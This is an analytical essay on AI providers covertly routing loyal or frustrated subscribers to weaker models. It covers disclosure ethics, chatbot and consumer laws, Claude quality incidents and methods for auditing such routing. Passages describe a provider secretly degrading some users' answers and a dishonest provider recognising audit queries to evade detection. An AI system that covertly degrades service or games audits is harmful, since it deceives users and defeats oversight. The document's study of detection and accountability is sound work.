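Suppose a provider announces that it will give a stronger model to anyone who gets several bad answers in a row. This seems acceptable, mainly because the rule is public. Loyal users also benefit from it whenever they have trouble themselves.

The announcement still leaves out where the extra computing power comes from. If all subscribers are promised at least 10 seconds of reasoning and frustrated users get 40, nobody has lost anything they were promised. But if the provider finds the extra time by cutting everyone else from 20 seconds to 5, it has disclosed only the part of the policy that users would like. It would need to publish the minimum reasoning time for all users as well as the priority given to frustrated ones.

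Secretly giving loyal users a weaker model is much harder to defend, and disclosing it probably would not make it acceptable. A vague notice that quality varies would not help anyone decide what to do. A precise notice would tell subscribers that they were getting a weaker model because they were unlikely to cancel. Many would then cancel, so a provider would have little reason to send it. If a policy is profitable only while the people it affects don't know about it, they probably would not have agreed to it.

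Some subscribers would stay even after reading the notice, and insurance gives an idea of how many. Since 2017, insurers have had to show customers last year's price next to the new one at renewal. The FCA estimates that this saves people £185 million a year, so the rule was well worth introducing, but it left most of the problem in place. In 2018, with the rule already in force, 6 million policyholders were still paying £1.2 billion too much.

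The provider would have a better case if it also let subscribers switch back to the stronger model with one click, or charged them less for the weaker one. People who kept the weaker model would then have a reason for choosing it. But the provider would then be selling a cheaper plan and would no longer need to predict who was loyal.

Disclosure would help least with people who are prone to compulsive use. A provider might openly say that it holds back its best answers from some users and releases them when this is most likely to keep those users trying. Noggle's account seems closer to the truth here than the view Susser and colleagues suggest, that manipulation has to be hidden, which would mean the openly stated practice was not manipulation. Gamblers know that slot machines pay out at random and that the casino wins in the long run, and some of them still can't stop. The provider would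 have picked these users because they found it hard to stop, so they would be least able to act on the warning.

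## Laws that bear on the practice

The British insurance rule explicitly bans a specific practice. AI providers don't seem to face a similar rule about quality, so a regulator or an unhappy subscriber would have to rely on laws written for other problems, such as addictive chatbots, manipulation, false advertising and personalised prices. In the United States, the general ban on deceiving customers is probably more useful than any of the new chatbot laws.

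### How California dropped its clause on unpredictable rewards

In 2025 California came close to restricting intermittent rewards from chatbots, through a clause in SB 243, State Senator Steve Padilla's bill on companion chatbots. These are AI systems that respond like a person and can meet a user's social needs. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) collects the official summaries of each version of the bill, and committee reports help to date the changes.

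| Version | What it required on rewards |
|---|---|
| Earliest versions | Reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions |
| 28 March 2025 | The same steps for users of all ages, but only for companion chatbots |
| 3 July 2025 | No change |
| 4 September 2025 | Nothing |
| Enacted, 13 October 2025 | Nothing |

The clause also required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) explains it as a response to how addictive companion chatbots are. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported it, arguing that "variable reward" mechanisms had long increased the use of other digital products at the expense of mental health. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's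 *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) still listed the clause first among the bill's requirements.

It is unclear why legislators removed the provision on rewards. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis of the September version, lists several recent changes, including the removal of independent audits, but not this one. It also quotes a letter in which the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support over four of the changes without mentioning rewards. CalMatters (2025) reports that a technology trade group came round to the bill after the changes, while child-safety groups turned against it. Industry pressure is therefore a plausible but undocumented explanation.

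The clause might not have limited uneven answers much. A court would have had to decide whether a good answer is a "reward" or just the product. If it is a reward, every language model already produces rewards at unpredictable intervals, so a court would probably have limited the clause to rewards an operator adds on purpose, such as points or affectionate messages. The wording about increased usage was similarly broad, since making a chatbot more useful also encourages people to use it.

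The enacted law deals mainly with disclosure and suicide prevention. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell people that a chatbot is artificial if they could mistake it for a human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the consumer group Public Citizen, classes SB 243 as protecting minors from "extreme harms" and puts several other bills in a separate category for manipulative features.

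One of those other bills is SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that even OpenAI supported it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces SB 243's rules for minors. From July 2027, the default limit for children using an operator's companion chatbots will be one hour per session and two hours a day. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively or discouraging them from taking breaks. The law brings back independent audits, but not the clause on unpredictable rewards.

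The time limits reduce what a provider could gain by making children ask again, since extra attempts can't raise their use above two hours a day. But a child who spends that time on poor answers has less left to get a good one.

### Oregon, Washington and other states

*AI Companion Legislation in the United States* (2026) reports that twelve states had laws on chatbots by July 2026. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), most of these laws exempt products not mainly intended for companionship, such as customer service, office software and virtual assistants. The laws may therefore not cover many of the products people use for tax forms or programming.

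Oregon's law is close to the clause that California dropped. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from giving minors rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", in order to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time they spend with it. Because of the words "or otherwise", nobody has to prove that the rewards were unpredictable.

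They do have to prove the purpose, which would be difficult if the answers were uneven because the provider was saving money, as in the routing model's advertising example. If a cheap model happened to keep teenagers trying, the provider could truthfully say it had only wanted to cut its computing bill.

Oregon also requires reasonable measures to stop companions from misrepresenting their identity or capabilities to minors. This could matter if a 16-year-old asked which model was answering and the chatbot named a better one. But the law covers only systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. It would not cover a general assistant that only responds to questions.

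Washington defines companion chatbots more broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, describes the state's definition as based on what a system can do, which makes a general assistant more likely to fall within it. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" used on minors. The bill's eight examples of these techniques include excessive praise, feigned loneliness when a minor tries to leave, and discouraging breaks.

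The examples don't mention reward schedules. The list may not be complete, but to count, a technique must cause the chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with the minor. A teenager who regenerates an algebra answer six times is probably not in such a relationship. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

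Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank. ITIF would prefer parental controls, partly because it considers some virtual rewards good for children, such as a chatbot celebrating a good mark in a test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act*, a bill from June 2026, would bar operators from giving minors "points or similar rewards" at unpredictable intervals with the intent to increase engagement. Unlike a badge for daily visits, a correct answer to a homework question is not similar to points.

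China's proposed rules on human-like AI services would also protect adults. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would bar providers from making addiction, dependence or psychological control a design goal, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. But it covers services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, so it would apply more easily to a virtual girlfriend than to a tax assistant.

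### Europe's ban on manipulation

Two bans in the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, could apply to ordinary assistants used by adults. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

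Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's "objective" or its "effect", so a router that learned to exploit certain users could fall under the bans even if no engineer intended the exploitation. This makes the bans better suited to AI than Oregon's test of purpose.

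In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that explain what counts as significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the person is. One of the guidelines' examples is a game that studies individual children's behaviour and creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, which is very close to the argument about intermittent rewards.

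A provider that did the same to adults would be in a stronger legal position. Being lonely or prone to compulsive use is not in itself a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b). Under the guidelines, loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation because anyone may experience it. Someone could still argue that the provider's technique was manipulative under Article 5(1)(a), but they would need evidence that it worked and did serious damage, such as lost sleep or large unwanted spending. No published experiment has shown this for chatbot answers of uneven quality.

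Quietly giving loyal subscribers a cheaper model is even harder to fit into the bans. It may be deceptive and may lead people to keep paying when they would otherwise have cancelled, but most people would not call losing part of the value of a €20 subscription significant harm. A lawyer could point out that the Act also mentions harm to groups and try to add up the losses of a million subscribers. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's courts would have to decide.

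The planned Digital Fairness Act might fill some of this gap. The Commission's 2025 consultation on it covered topics including addictive design, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so it could not bind anyone for some time. The Act would help here only if "unfair personalisation" came to cover the quality of a service as well as its advertising and price.

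### AT&T's slow "unlimited" plans

The closest American precedent concerns mobile phones. AT&T stopped selling unlimited data plans to new smartphone customers in 2010 but let existing customers keep theirs. In 2011 it began slowing those customers' data for the rest of the billing period once they had used a certain amount, in some cases as little as two gigabytes.

In October 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued AT&T. According to its complaint, the company had slowed service for at least 3.5 million customers more than 25 million times, sometimes by nearly 90%, making it hard to watch videos or use maps. People in AT&T's own focus groups had objected to the idea, feeling that "unlimited should mean unlimited". Customers who left early because of the slow speeds had to pay a termination fee.

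The FTC relied on two parts of the same law. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it passes a three-part test:

unfair = substantial injury + customers cannot reasonably avoid it + benefits do not outweigh it

The FTC argued that AT&T's conduct was deceptive because it had not adequately told customers about the slowdowns, and unfair because it had signed them up to long contracts for unlimited data and then changed what they got.

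AT&T replied that the FTC had no authority over it because it was a telephone company, and this argument delayed the case until a federal appeals court rejected it in 2018. In November 2019, AT&T settled and agreed to pay $60 million, most of it to customers. Divided equally among 3.5 million people, the $60 million would come to about $17 each. The company also agreed to stop advertising the speed or amount of its data without disclosing any important restrictions prominently, rather than in fine print or behind hidden links.

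The settlement let AT&T keep slowing customers' data as long as it told them, so the case supports a right to honest advertising more than a right to equal service. The case also ended without a final judgment on whether the slowdowns were deceptive or unfair, which makes it a weaker precedent than a win in court.

AT&T slowed customers' data based on how much they used, and the FTC did not accuse it of predicting who would stay. But everyone affected was a long-standing customer, because nobody else could have one of these plans. They also had a reason to put up with worse service, since they could not get the plan back if they gave it up.

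A similar case against an AI provider would be harder to prove. "Unlimited" is a simple promise, and a customer can measure a connection that slows by 90%. AI companies tend to promise "access" to a model or "more" usage, and outsiders would struggle to notice a small drop in accuracy. The FTC could demand internal documents that reveal the drop, as it did with AT&T's focus groups, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

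### Do rules about prices reach quality?

New York already requires a notice when an algorithm has used someone's personal data to set a price. In June 2026 its legislature passed the One Fair Price Act. According to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), it would ban algorithms from using personal data to offer customers different prices "for the same goods or services", with an exception for genuine discounts. Godoy (2026) reported that the act would replace the notice requirement, that Maryland and Connecticut had passed similar bills, and that New York's governor had until the end of the year to act on it. Clark Hill, in *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026), expected no decision before the November election.

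An economist might see little difference between charging loyal subscribers more and giving them less for the same money. Suppose a new subscriber and a loyal one each pay $20 a month and ask 100 questions. If the model answers 85 correctly for the new subscriber and 80 for the loyal one, the loyal subscriber pays 25 cents per correct answer instead of 23.5, or about 6% more.

The New York bill probably would not cover this practice, because both users pay the same price. The provider could also argue that two different models are not "the same service". To apply the bill, a court would have to read "price" as value for money, and that reading would also cover a restaurant that gives its regulars bigger portions.

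A law that covers only prices could encourage companies to vary quality instead, which is why the British insurance rules also cover service. New York's bill would be more useful against the half-price offers that some ChatGPT subscribers get when they try to cancel, if an algorithm uses personal data to choose who gets them. The exception for genuine discounts might still apply.

The wording of Chinese law fits this practice better. Many Chinese consumers complain of "big data killing the familiar", meaning that platforms use what they know about regular customers to charge them more. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, forbids unreasonable differences in price "and other transaction conditions" when an algorithm makes the decision. Article 21 of China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms has similar wording and mentions differences based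 on consumers' preferences and buying habits.

The quality of the service is arguably one of these conditions, especially if the provider changes it without telling the customer. The word "unreasonable" weakens the rule. Extra help for people whose requests are failing would often count as reasonable, but a provider would struggle to justify giving someone less because they are unlikely to complain.

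Since 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell consumers when an automated decision has personalised the price, but that duty doesn't extend to quality. The Digital Content Directive requires a digital service to match its description and to perform as well as a consumer can reasonably expect. If the provider changes an ongoing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to that standard, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. Consumers can usually cancel free of charge if the change harms their use of the service more than slightly. These rules fit the case of a subscriber who signed up for one model and now gets another, whether or not anyone made a prediction about them.

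### What Europeans could find out about their own profile

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the only one of these laws that directly covers the prediction of whether a user will stay. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including by predicting their behaviour. A churn score attached to a subscriber's account clearly qualifies as profiling.

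The provider must tell people why it uses their data and on what legal basis. If it relies on its own "legitimate interests", as companies commonly do for this kind of analysis, users can object, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the user's interests. Saving a few cents on that user's answers seems unlikely to qualify. Users can also ask for a copy of their personal data, which should include any score the provider has calculated about them.

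Article 22 of the GDPR is probably too narrow to cover this practice. It restricts decisions made entirely by software, but only if they have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan meets that test, but sending their recipe question to a cheaper model does not. Giving worse service to someone who relies on the assistant for medical questions could meet it, although the provider would argue that it never decided anything about their health.

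These rights are also easier to use against a stored score than against a router that has learned to respond to loyalty. If the router picks a model directly from someone's history, there may be no score to hand over. The law still applies to the processing, but the user would get only a copy of their chat history and a general explanation.

### A loyal subscriber and a cheaper model

Suppose a general assistant costs $20 a month, or €20 in Europe, and its sign-up page promises "our most capable model". The provider predicts which adult subscribers will stay for at least another year and, without telling anyone, sends most of their requests to a cheaper model under the same name. A local company in China does the same.

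| Law | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
| Oregon's and Washington's clauses on engagement | No. They protect minors. |
| New York's One Fair Price Act, if in force | Probably not. Everyone pays the same price. |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Yes. The provider promised one model and supplied another. |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not. The harm to each person is small. |
| EU consumer law on digital services | Yes. The service no longer matches its description. |
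| GDPR | Yes. The provider hid the purpose of the profiling. |
| China's rules on differential treatment | Probably, if quality counts as a transaction condition. |

The American case depends heavily on what the sign-up page promised. If the provider had promised only "access to advanced AI", the FTC would have to argue that reasonable subscribers expect the same plan to give everyone the same service, and that the provider misled them by staying silent. This is a decent argument, because few people would guess that being likely to stay could get them worse service. But the provider could cite its terms of service and point out that many assistants openly switch between models.

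The FTC could then argue instead that the practice is unfair. If the cheaper model makes the service worth $2 a month less to each of a million loyal subscribers, together they lose $24 million a year. The FTC treats a small loss to many people as a substantial injury. Subscribers can't avoid a loss they don't know about. The provider could still argue that the savings pay for its free plan, but it would need evidence.

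Each subscriber in this example loses $24 a year, so hardly anyone would sue alone. American subscribers might join a class action under state consumer law, but many companies' terms require individual arbitration. A regulator would probably have to bring the case, but a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the FTC to win refunds in court.

The chatbot laws would not help teenagers much in this example either. Even if the assistant counted as a companion, the provider would be saving money on teenagers, not rewarding them or prolonging a relationship. Oregon's rule on misrepresentation might apply if a teenager asked the assistant which model it was and it gave a false answer.

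If the provider rewrote its sign-up page to state clearly that subscribers who seem likely to stay will get a cheaper model, people who joined after that would lose most of the American deception claim and much of the European claim that the service doesn't match its description. Europeans could still object to the profiling, and a Chinese regulator could still find the difference in treatment unreasonable. American subscribers who disliked the policy would mostly have to cancel.

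## How the practice could be disclosed and detected

Most of these laws would help only if someone found out what the provider was doing, which is hard from outside the company. Even when many people complain at once, a provider can take weeks to work out why its own product has got worse.

### Complaints that Claude had got worse

In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers were getting worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults that the company eventually found: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The routing fault affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ (2025). Users waiting for an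 answer can't tell whether a request went to the wrong server by mistake or because the provider sent it there on purpose.

The complaints returned in spring 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter, quotes an Axios report in which a senior director at the chipmaker AMD said Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model to save computing power for a newer one. Anthropic denied this. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reports that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

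In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three separate changes.

| Dates (2026) | What changed | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour |
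| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction told the model to write less | Users of the three affected models |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It announced the change in the product and later added reminders that people could choose a higher level, but most users kept the medium setting. The bug in the second row was accidental. It made the model forgetful for people who returned from a long break, such as lunch, but not for those who worked straight through.

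The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it struggled at first to tell the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction to write less, but broader tests later included one on which the instruction lowered scores by 3%.

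Axios also mentions the theory that people had got used to good answers and begun to notice the flaws. That may explain some of the complaints, but the users were right that something had changed. There is no evidence for the motive they suspected, or that any of the changes depended on who was likely to cancel.

### A limit that users could not see

In June 2026 Anthropic planned to give some people worse answers because of the content of their requests, without telling them at the time. The system card released with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a long document about the model's safety, disclosed a limit on help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

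Fable's other restrictions, on subjects such as cybersecurity, openly passed a request to an older model. This restriction kept Fable answering but made it less effective. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original text, which lists three methods Anthropic could use: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, or using a slightly retrained version.

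Ready, a developer who trains small AI models for a travel app, worried that the hidden limit could be triggered by mistake. After a bad answer, a developer would not know whether the model had made an error, the problem was impossible or the limit had been triggered. The 0.03% figure is not very reassuring because it is a share of requests, and a few people who work on AI every day could account for most of the affected ones.

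Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within about a day. Its explanation, reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weak points. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and would stop fewer innocent requests by mistake. This benefits the people whose requests get through, but anyone stopped by mistake can't appeal because they don't know it has happened.

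The critics learned about the limit within hours of the release by reading Anthropic's own document, without having to measure the answers. In spring, users could judge from their own work, but they still argued for weeks about whether anything had changed. Written disclosure was much more effective than detection here, although another company might conclude from the backlash that writing nothing down is safer.

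### What different disclosures reveal

A provider could tell users about allocation in several ways, and some would reveal much more than others.

| Disclosure | What a user learns | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that routing occurs | The model may vary | When it varies, and why |
| A label on each answer | Which model answered | The reason, and how long the model thought |
| A list of the user data that affect allocation | Whether loyalty or past behaviour counts | How much each item matters |
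| A right to a fixed model | What they will get next time | Changes to the settings behind the name |

Anthropic now labels answers when a request triggers one of Fable's safeguards. According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's apps pass the request to the latest Claude Opus model and tell the user which model it went to. By default, the developer interface blocks the request and returns a category of reason for the refusal, which helps the developer decide whether to rewrite the request or use another product.

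A label naming the model would not have helped most Claude Code users in March, because the name was accurate and only the model's reasoning effort had changed. A useful label would also include the thinking time or effort level, but it would still not show what other users got.

The list of data is the only disclosure in the table that directly addresses stickiness. If it named the signals that lead to better answers, users could fake them, but a provider that doesn't use such signals can say so without revealing anything users could exploit. A right to a fixed model, which Mahmood also suggests, protects users even if they don't understand the provider's reasons. However, users may miss improvements, and the provider has to keep old models running.

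A short disclosure could combine all four:

> For each request on this plan, we choose one of two models and set its thinking time. The choice depends on your request, the tools it needs, our safety rules and how busy our servers are. It does not depend on how long you have subscribed, how often you visit or any estimate of whether you will stay. We do not use whether people stay to train the system that makes the choice. Each answer shows the model, the thinking time and the main reason for the choice. We sometimes test changes on randomly chosen users, and your settings page shows any test you are in. You can fix your model and thinking time, and we will give you 30 days' notice before changing either.

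The sentence about training matters because a router rewarded for renewals could learn to favour wavering users without seeing their account histories. A company would probably object most to the sentence about tests, since people who know they are in a test may behave differently. The company could name the test without revealing which version the user has.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

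As described earlier, OpenAI has publicly committed not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a published constitution, which sets out the values it wants the model to have. Under it, Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the person's real interests. These commitments are worthwhile, and they would be a reason not to deliberately make people retry, but a provider could keep them and still give loyal subscribers a cheaper model.

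During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) told users that the company never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". The phrase "other factors" is broad enough to include a forecast of who will cancel. The April 2026 update shortens this to "We never intentionally degrade our models".

Anthropic announced the hidden limit on Fable 5 less than seven weeks after publishing its April update. The company could argue that a safeguard against certain uses is different from degrading a model for ordinary customers, and that it had disclosed the limit in the system card. Even so, the episode shows how much such a promise still allows. The shorter version of the promise also refers only to models, and lowering the default effort made Claude Code's answers worse without changing the model.

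None of these statements mentions predictions about whether a user will stay. A promise about allocation would need to cover the whole service, including thinking time, speed and tools, and name the information the provider will not use.

### Testing with matched accounts

An outsider could look for the practice by comparing accounts that differ only in how likely their owners seem to stay. For example, an auditor might open two groups of accounts on the same plan in the same country. The auditor would use the first group daily and never complain. With the second, the auditor would log in less and less often, regenerate answers and open the cancellation page. The auditor would then give both groups the same tasks, with answers that can be marked right or wrong.

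If the auditor always tested the loyal accounts first, worse service caused by a busy server could look like a penalty for loyalty. The auditor should send each task to both groups within a few minutes of each other, in random order, and spread the tasks over different hours and days.

The number of tasks needed depends mostly on the size of the difference:

tasks per group ≈ 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

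Here p1 and p2 are the two groups' success rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

| Success rate falls from 70% to | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 350 |
| 65% | about 1,370 |
| 67% | about 3,760 |
| 68% | about 8,390 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. If the 3% drop in Anthropic's test meant three percentage points from a starting rate of 70%, a user would have needed about 3,760 tasks during the four days the new instruction was in place, and as many without it.

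A provider could make the practice hard to find by degrading only a small share of requests, as the last row shows. Suppose it sends one in ten of a loyal user's requests to a cheap model that succeeds half the time. The user's overall success rate falls from 70% to 68%, and the auditor needs six times as many tasks to detect that fall as to detect a fall to 65%.

Giving both accounts the same tasks can considerably reduce the number needed, because the auditor can ignore tasks that both get right or both get wrong. If the loyal account alone fails ten of every 100 tasks and the wavering account alone fails five, about 470 tasks are enough to detect the five-point gap.

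One pair of accounts would not be enough, however many tasks the auditor ran on them, because the provider might have put the two accounts in different A/B tests, which would create a real difference unrelated to loyalty. Suppose the auditor runs 50 tasks on each account, and 1% of the variation in success comes from lasting differences between accounts. Without the reduction in sample size from pairing tasks, the auditor would need about 2,050 tasks in each group, from 41 accounts. At $20 a month, keeping 41 loyal accounts for two years would cost nearly $20,000 before the test began.

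### Are two accounts getting the same model?

An auditor can also test whether two sets of answers come from the same model, without marking any of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that relies on the fact that a language model's answers to a question vary, but in a characteristic way. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from sources A and B and measures how similar they are, for example by counting the positions where two answers have the same character. The distance between the sources is then

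distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

For example, if two answers from A match at 30% of positions on average, two from B also match at 30%, and an answer from A and one from B match at 24%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. If A and B are the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To find out whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the auditor mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the distance again, perhaps a thousand times. If the real distance is bigger than 95% of the random ones, the sources probably differ.

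In simulations with about 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. It nearly always detected when one model replaced another, except when the two came from the same family. It had only a 75% chance of distinguishing the small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and a provider looking to save money might well substitute a smaller model from the same family as the one it advertises.

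Gao and colleagues then checked companies that sold access to Llama models in summer 2024. Of 31 versions on sale, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the model Meta had released, and each check cost less than a dollar. The results are too old to establish which companies do this now, but they show that undisclosed differences were common in a market where customers could have checked.

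An auditor could use the same test to compare a loyal user's account with that of a user likely to leave. This wouldn't require a copy of the original model, because each account would serve as the reference for the other. But the test doesn't show which answers are better, so an auditor who found a difference would still need to grade some of them.

Newer tests are much cheaper, but most are designed for the interface that developers use. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, ask a model for a single token, which is a word or part of one, and record the probabilities of the possible choices. Their test can detect a single step of further training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's output. It looks for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost equally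 probable, because a tiny change in the model can then change which one is more likely. This works best when the user can turn down the randomness of the answers, which chatbot apps generally don't allow.

*AgentProv* (2026) covers AI agents, which use tools such as web search to carry out tasks. It compares how often each service picks each tool in a set of standard situations. This method might suit coding assistants, whose long answers are hard to compare word by word.

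### How an outside audit can go wrong

A dishonest provider could try to recognise the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that if audit questions look unusual, such a provider can send them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Identical tasks arriving from 82 accounts within minutes of each other would look unusual. The auditor could reword the tasks for each account, but that would make the comparison less exact.

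An audit that uses test accounts may miss the practice. A new account used to submit graded exercises all day doesn't resemble a loyal subscriber's, so the provider's forecast might not classify it as likely to stay. The audit would then find no difference even if real subscribers were getting worse answers. The provider could also close the accounts if its terms of service forbid automated use.

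Recruiting real subscribers would avoid much of this. Suppose 200 long-standing users agree to take part, and the auditor asks a random half to open the cancellation page and regenerate answers more often. Because the split is random, any later difference between the halves must come from the change in behaviour or from luck. The volunteers would need to turn off the chatbot's memory for the test questions so that their different histories don't affect the answers.

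The motive would still be hard to prove. If the auditor had also asked half the volunteers to work less often during the Claude Code bug, that half would have returned to more idle sessions and received worse answers. The audit would have correctly shown that behaviour affected quality, but an accusation of deliberate discrimination would have been false.

Companies also change their models during a test. Sending tasks to both groups at the same time helps when a change reaches everyone at once. But after the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised to introduce risky changes gradually. This is sensible engineering, and it means more users will be on different versions at the same time.

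Researchers disagree about how much outside tests can achieve. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls methods that rely only on software "fundamentally unreliable", because tests on text need many questions and miss subtle substitutions, while random variation in the computing makes tests on probabilities unreliable. Chauvin and colleagues find that averaging reduces the effect of that variation enough to track changes. Part of the disagreement may come from testing for different things, since detecting that a service has changed is easier than proving which model a dishonest company is running.

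### Looking inside the company

Someone with access to the router could test for the practice more directly by taking a real request, keeping the plan, server load and safety rules the same, and replacing the user's history with that of someone about to cancel. If the router then chose a different model or thinking time, the forecast of whether the user will stay, or something closely related to it, would be affecting the service.

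This test needs no marked answers and far fewer requests. If swapping the history changes the router's choice in 1% of requests, an inspector who makes 300 swaps has a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. The inspector should also repeat some requests with nothing changed, in case the router makes some choices at random.

A company could prevent the most obvious abuse by keeping churn scores, visits to the cancellation page and subscription length out of the systems that serve answers. Its marketing department could still use this data to decide who gets a discount. The company should also not count renewals as a success when training the router, which assigns requests to models.

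Frustration is harder to classify, because banning the router from using failed attempts as a signal would stop it from helping people who are struggling. A workable rule might let the router use what has happened in the current task but not what the company expects the customer to do next month. The company would still need the swap test to check that the rule was working.

Allocation logs would let an inspector check past decisions. For each request, the company would record the model, thinking time, plan, server load, router version, any A/B test and the reason for the choice. It could leave out the text of the conversation. If each entry took 200 bytes, a billion requests would fill only 200 gigabytes. An inspector could compare the thinking time given to users with high and low churn scores on the same plan, at similar times and for similar kinds of request.

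Such logs could also have shortened the argument over Claude Code, because Anthropic could have matched complaints to the settings each person had at the time. The logs would also record when people used the service, which creates a privacy risk, so the company should limit who can see them and delete them after a fixed period.

An inspector has to trust that the provider has shown them the real router and logs. Secure hardware could help by producing cryptographic proof of which model ran. This would expose a provider that mislabeled the model behind an answer, but it would not show why the provider chose that model for that user.

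### Contracts that discourage cheating

Some dishonesty may be impossible to catch from outside. *Strategic Self-Consistency* shows that a provider can charge for unnecessary reasoning in a way that no audit can reliably detect. An alternative is to make honest service more profitable.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, design a rule for a customer who has many questions and can choose between several providers. A provider can cheat by secretly using a cheaper model or by padding its answers, since the customer pays by length. The customer announces the rule in advance, and it has four stages:

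1. The customer gives every provider a batch of test questions and works out the value of its answers, minus the price.
2. The best provider gets most of the remaining questions. It has to keep its average value at about the level that the second-best provider reached in the test, or it loses the work.
3. The customer gives each provider another batch without checking the answers. The best provider gets its batch only if it met the target.
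4. The customer hands out a last unchecked batch, which is larger for providers that gave better value in the test.

The customer expects the providers to answer the unchecked questions as cheaply as possible and charge as much as they can. The profit from these questions rewards the providers for behaving honestly earlier. Without it, a provider could gain by cheating in the test or near the end of the main stage.

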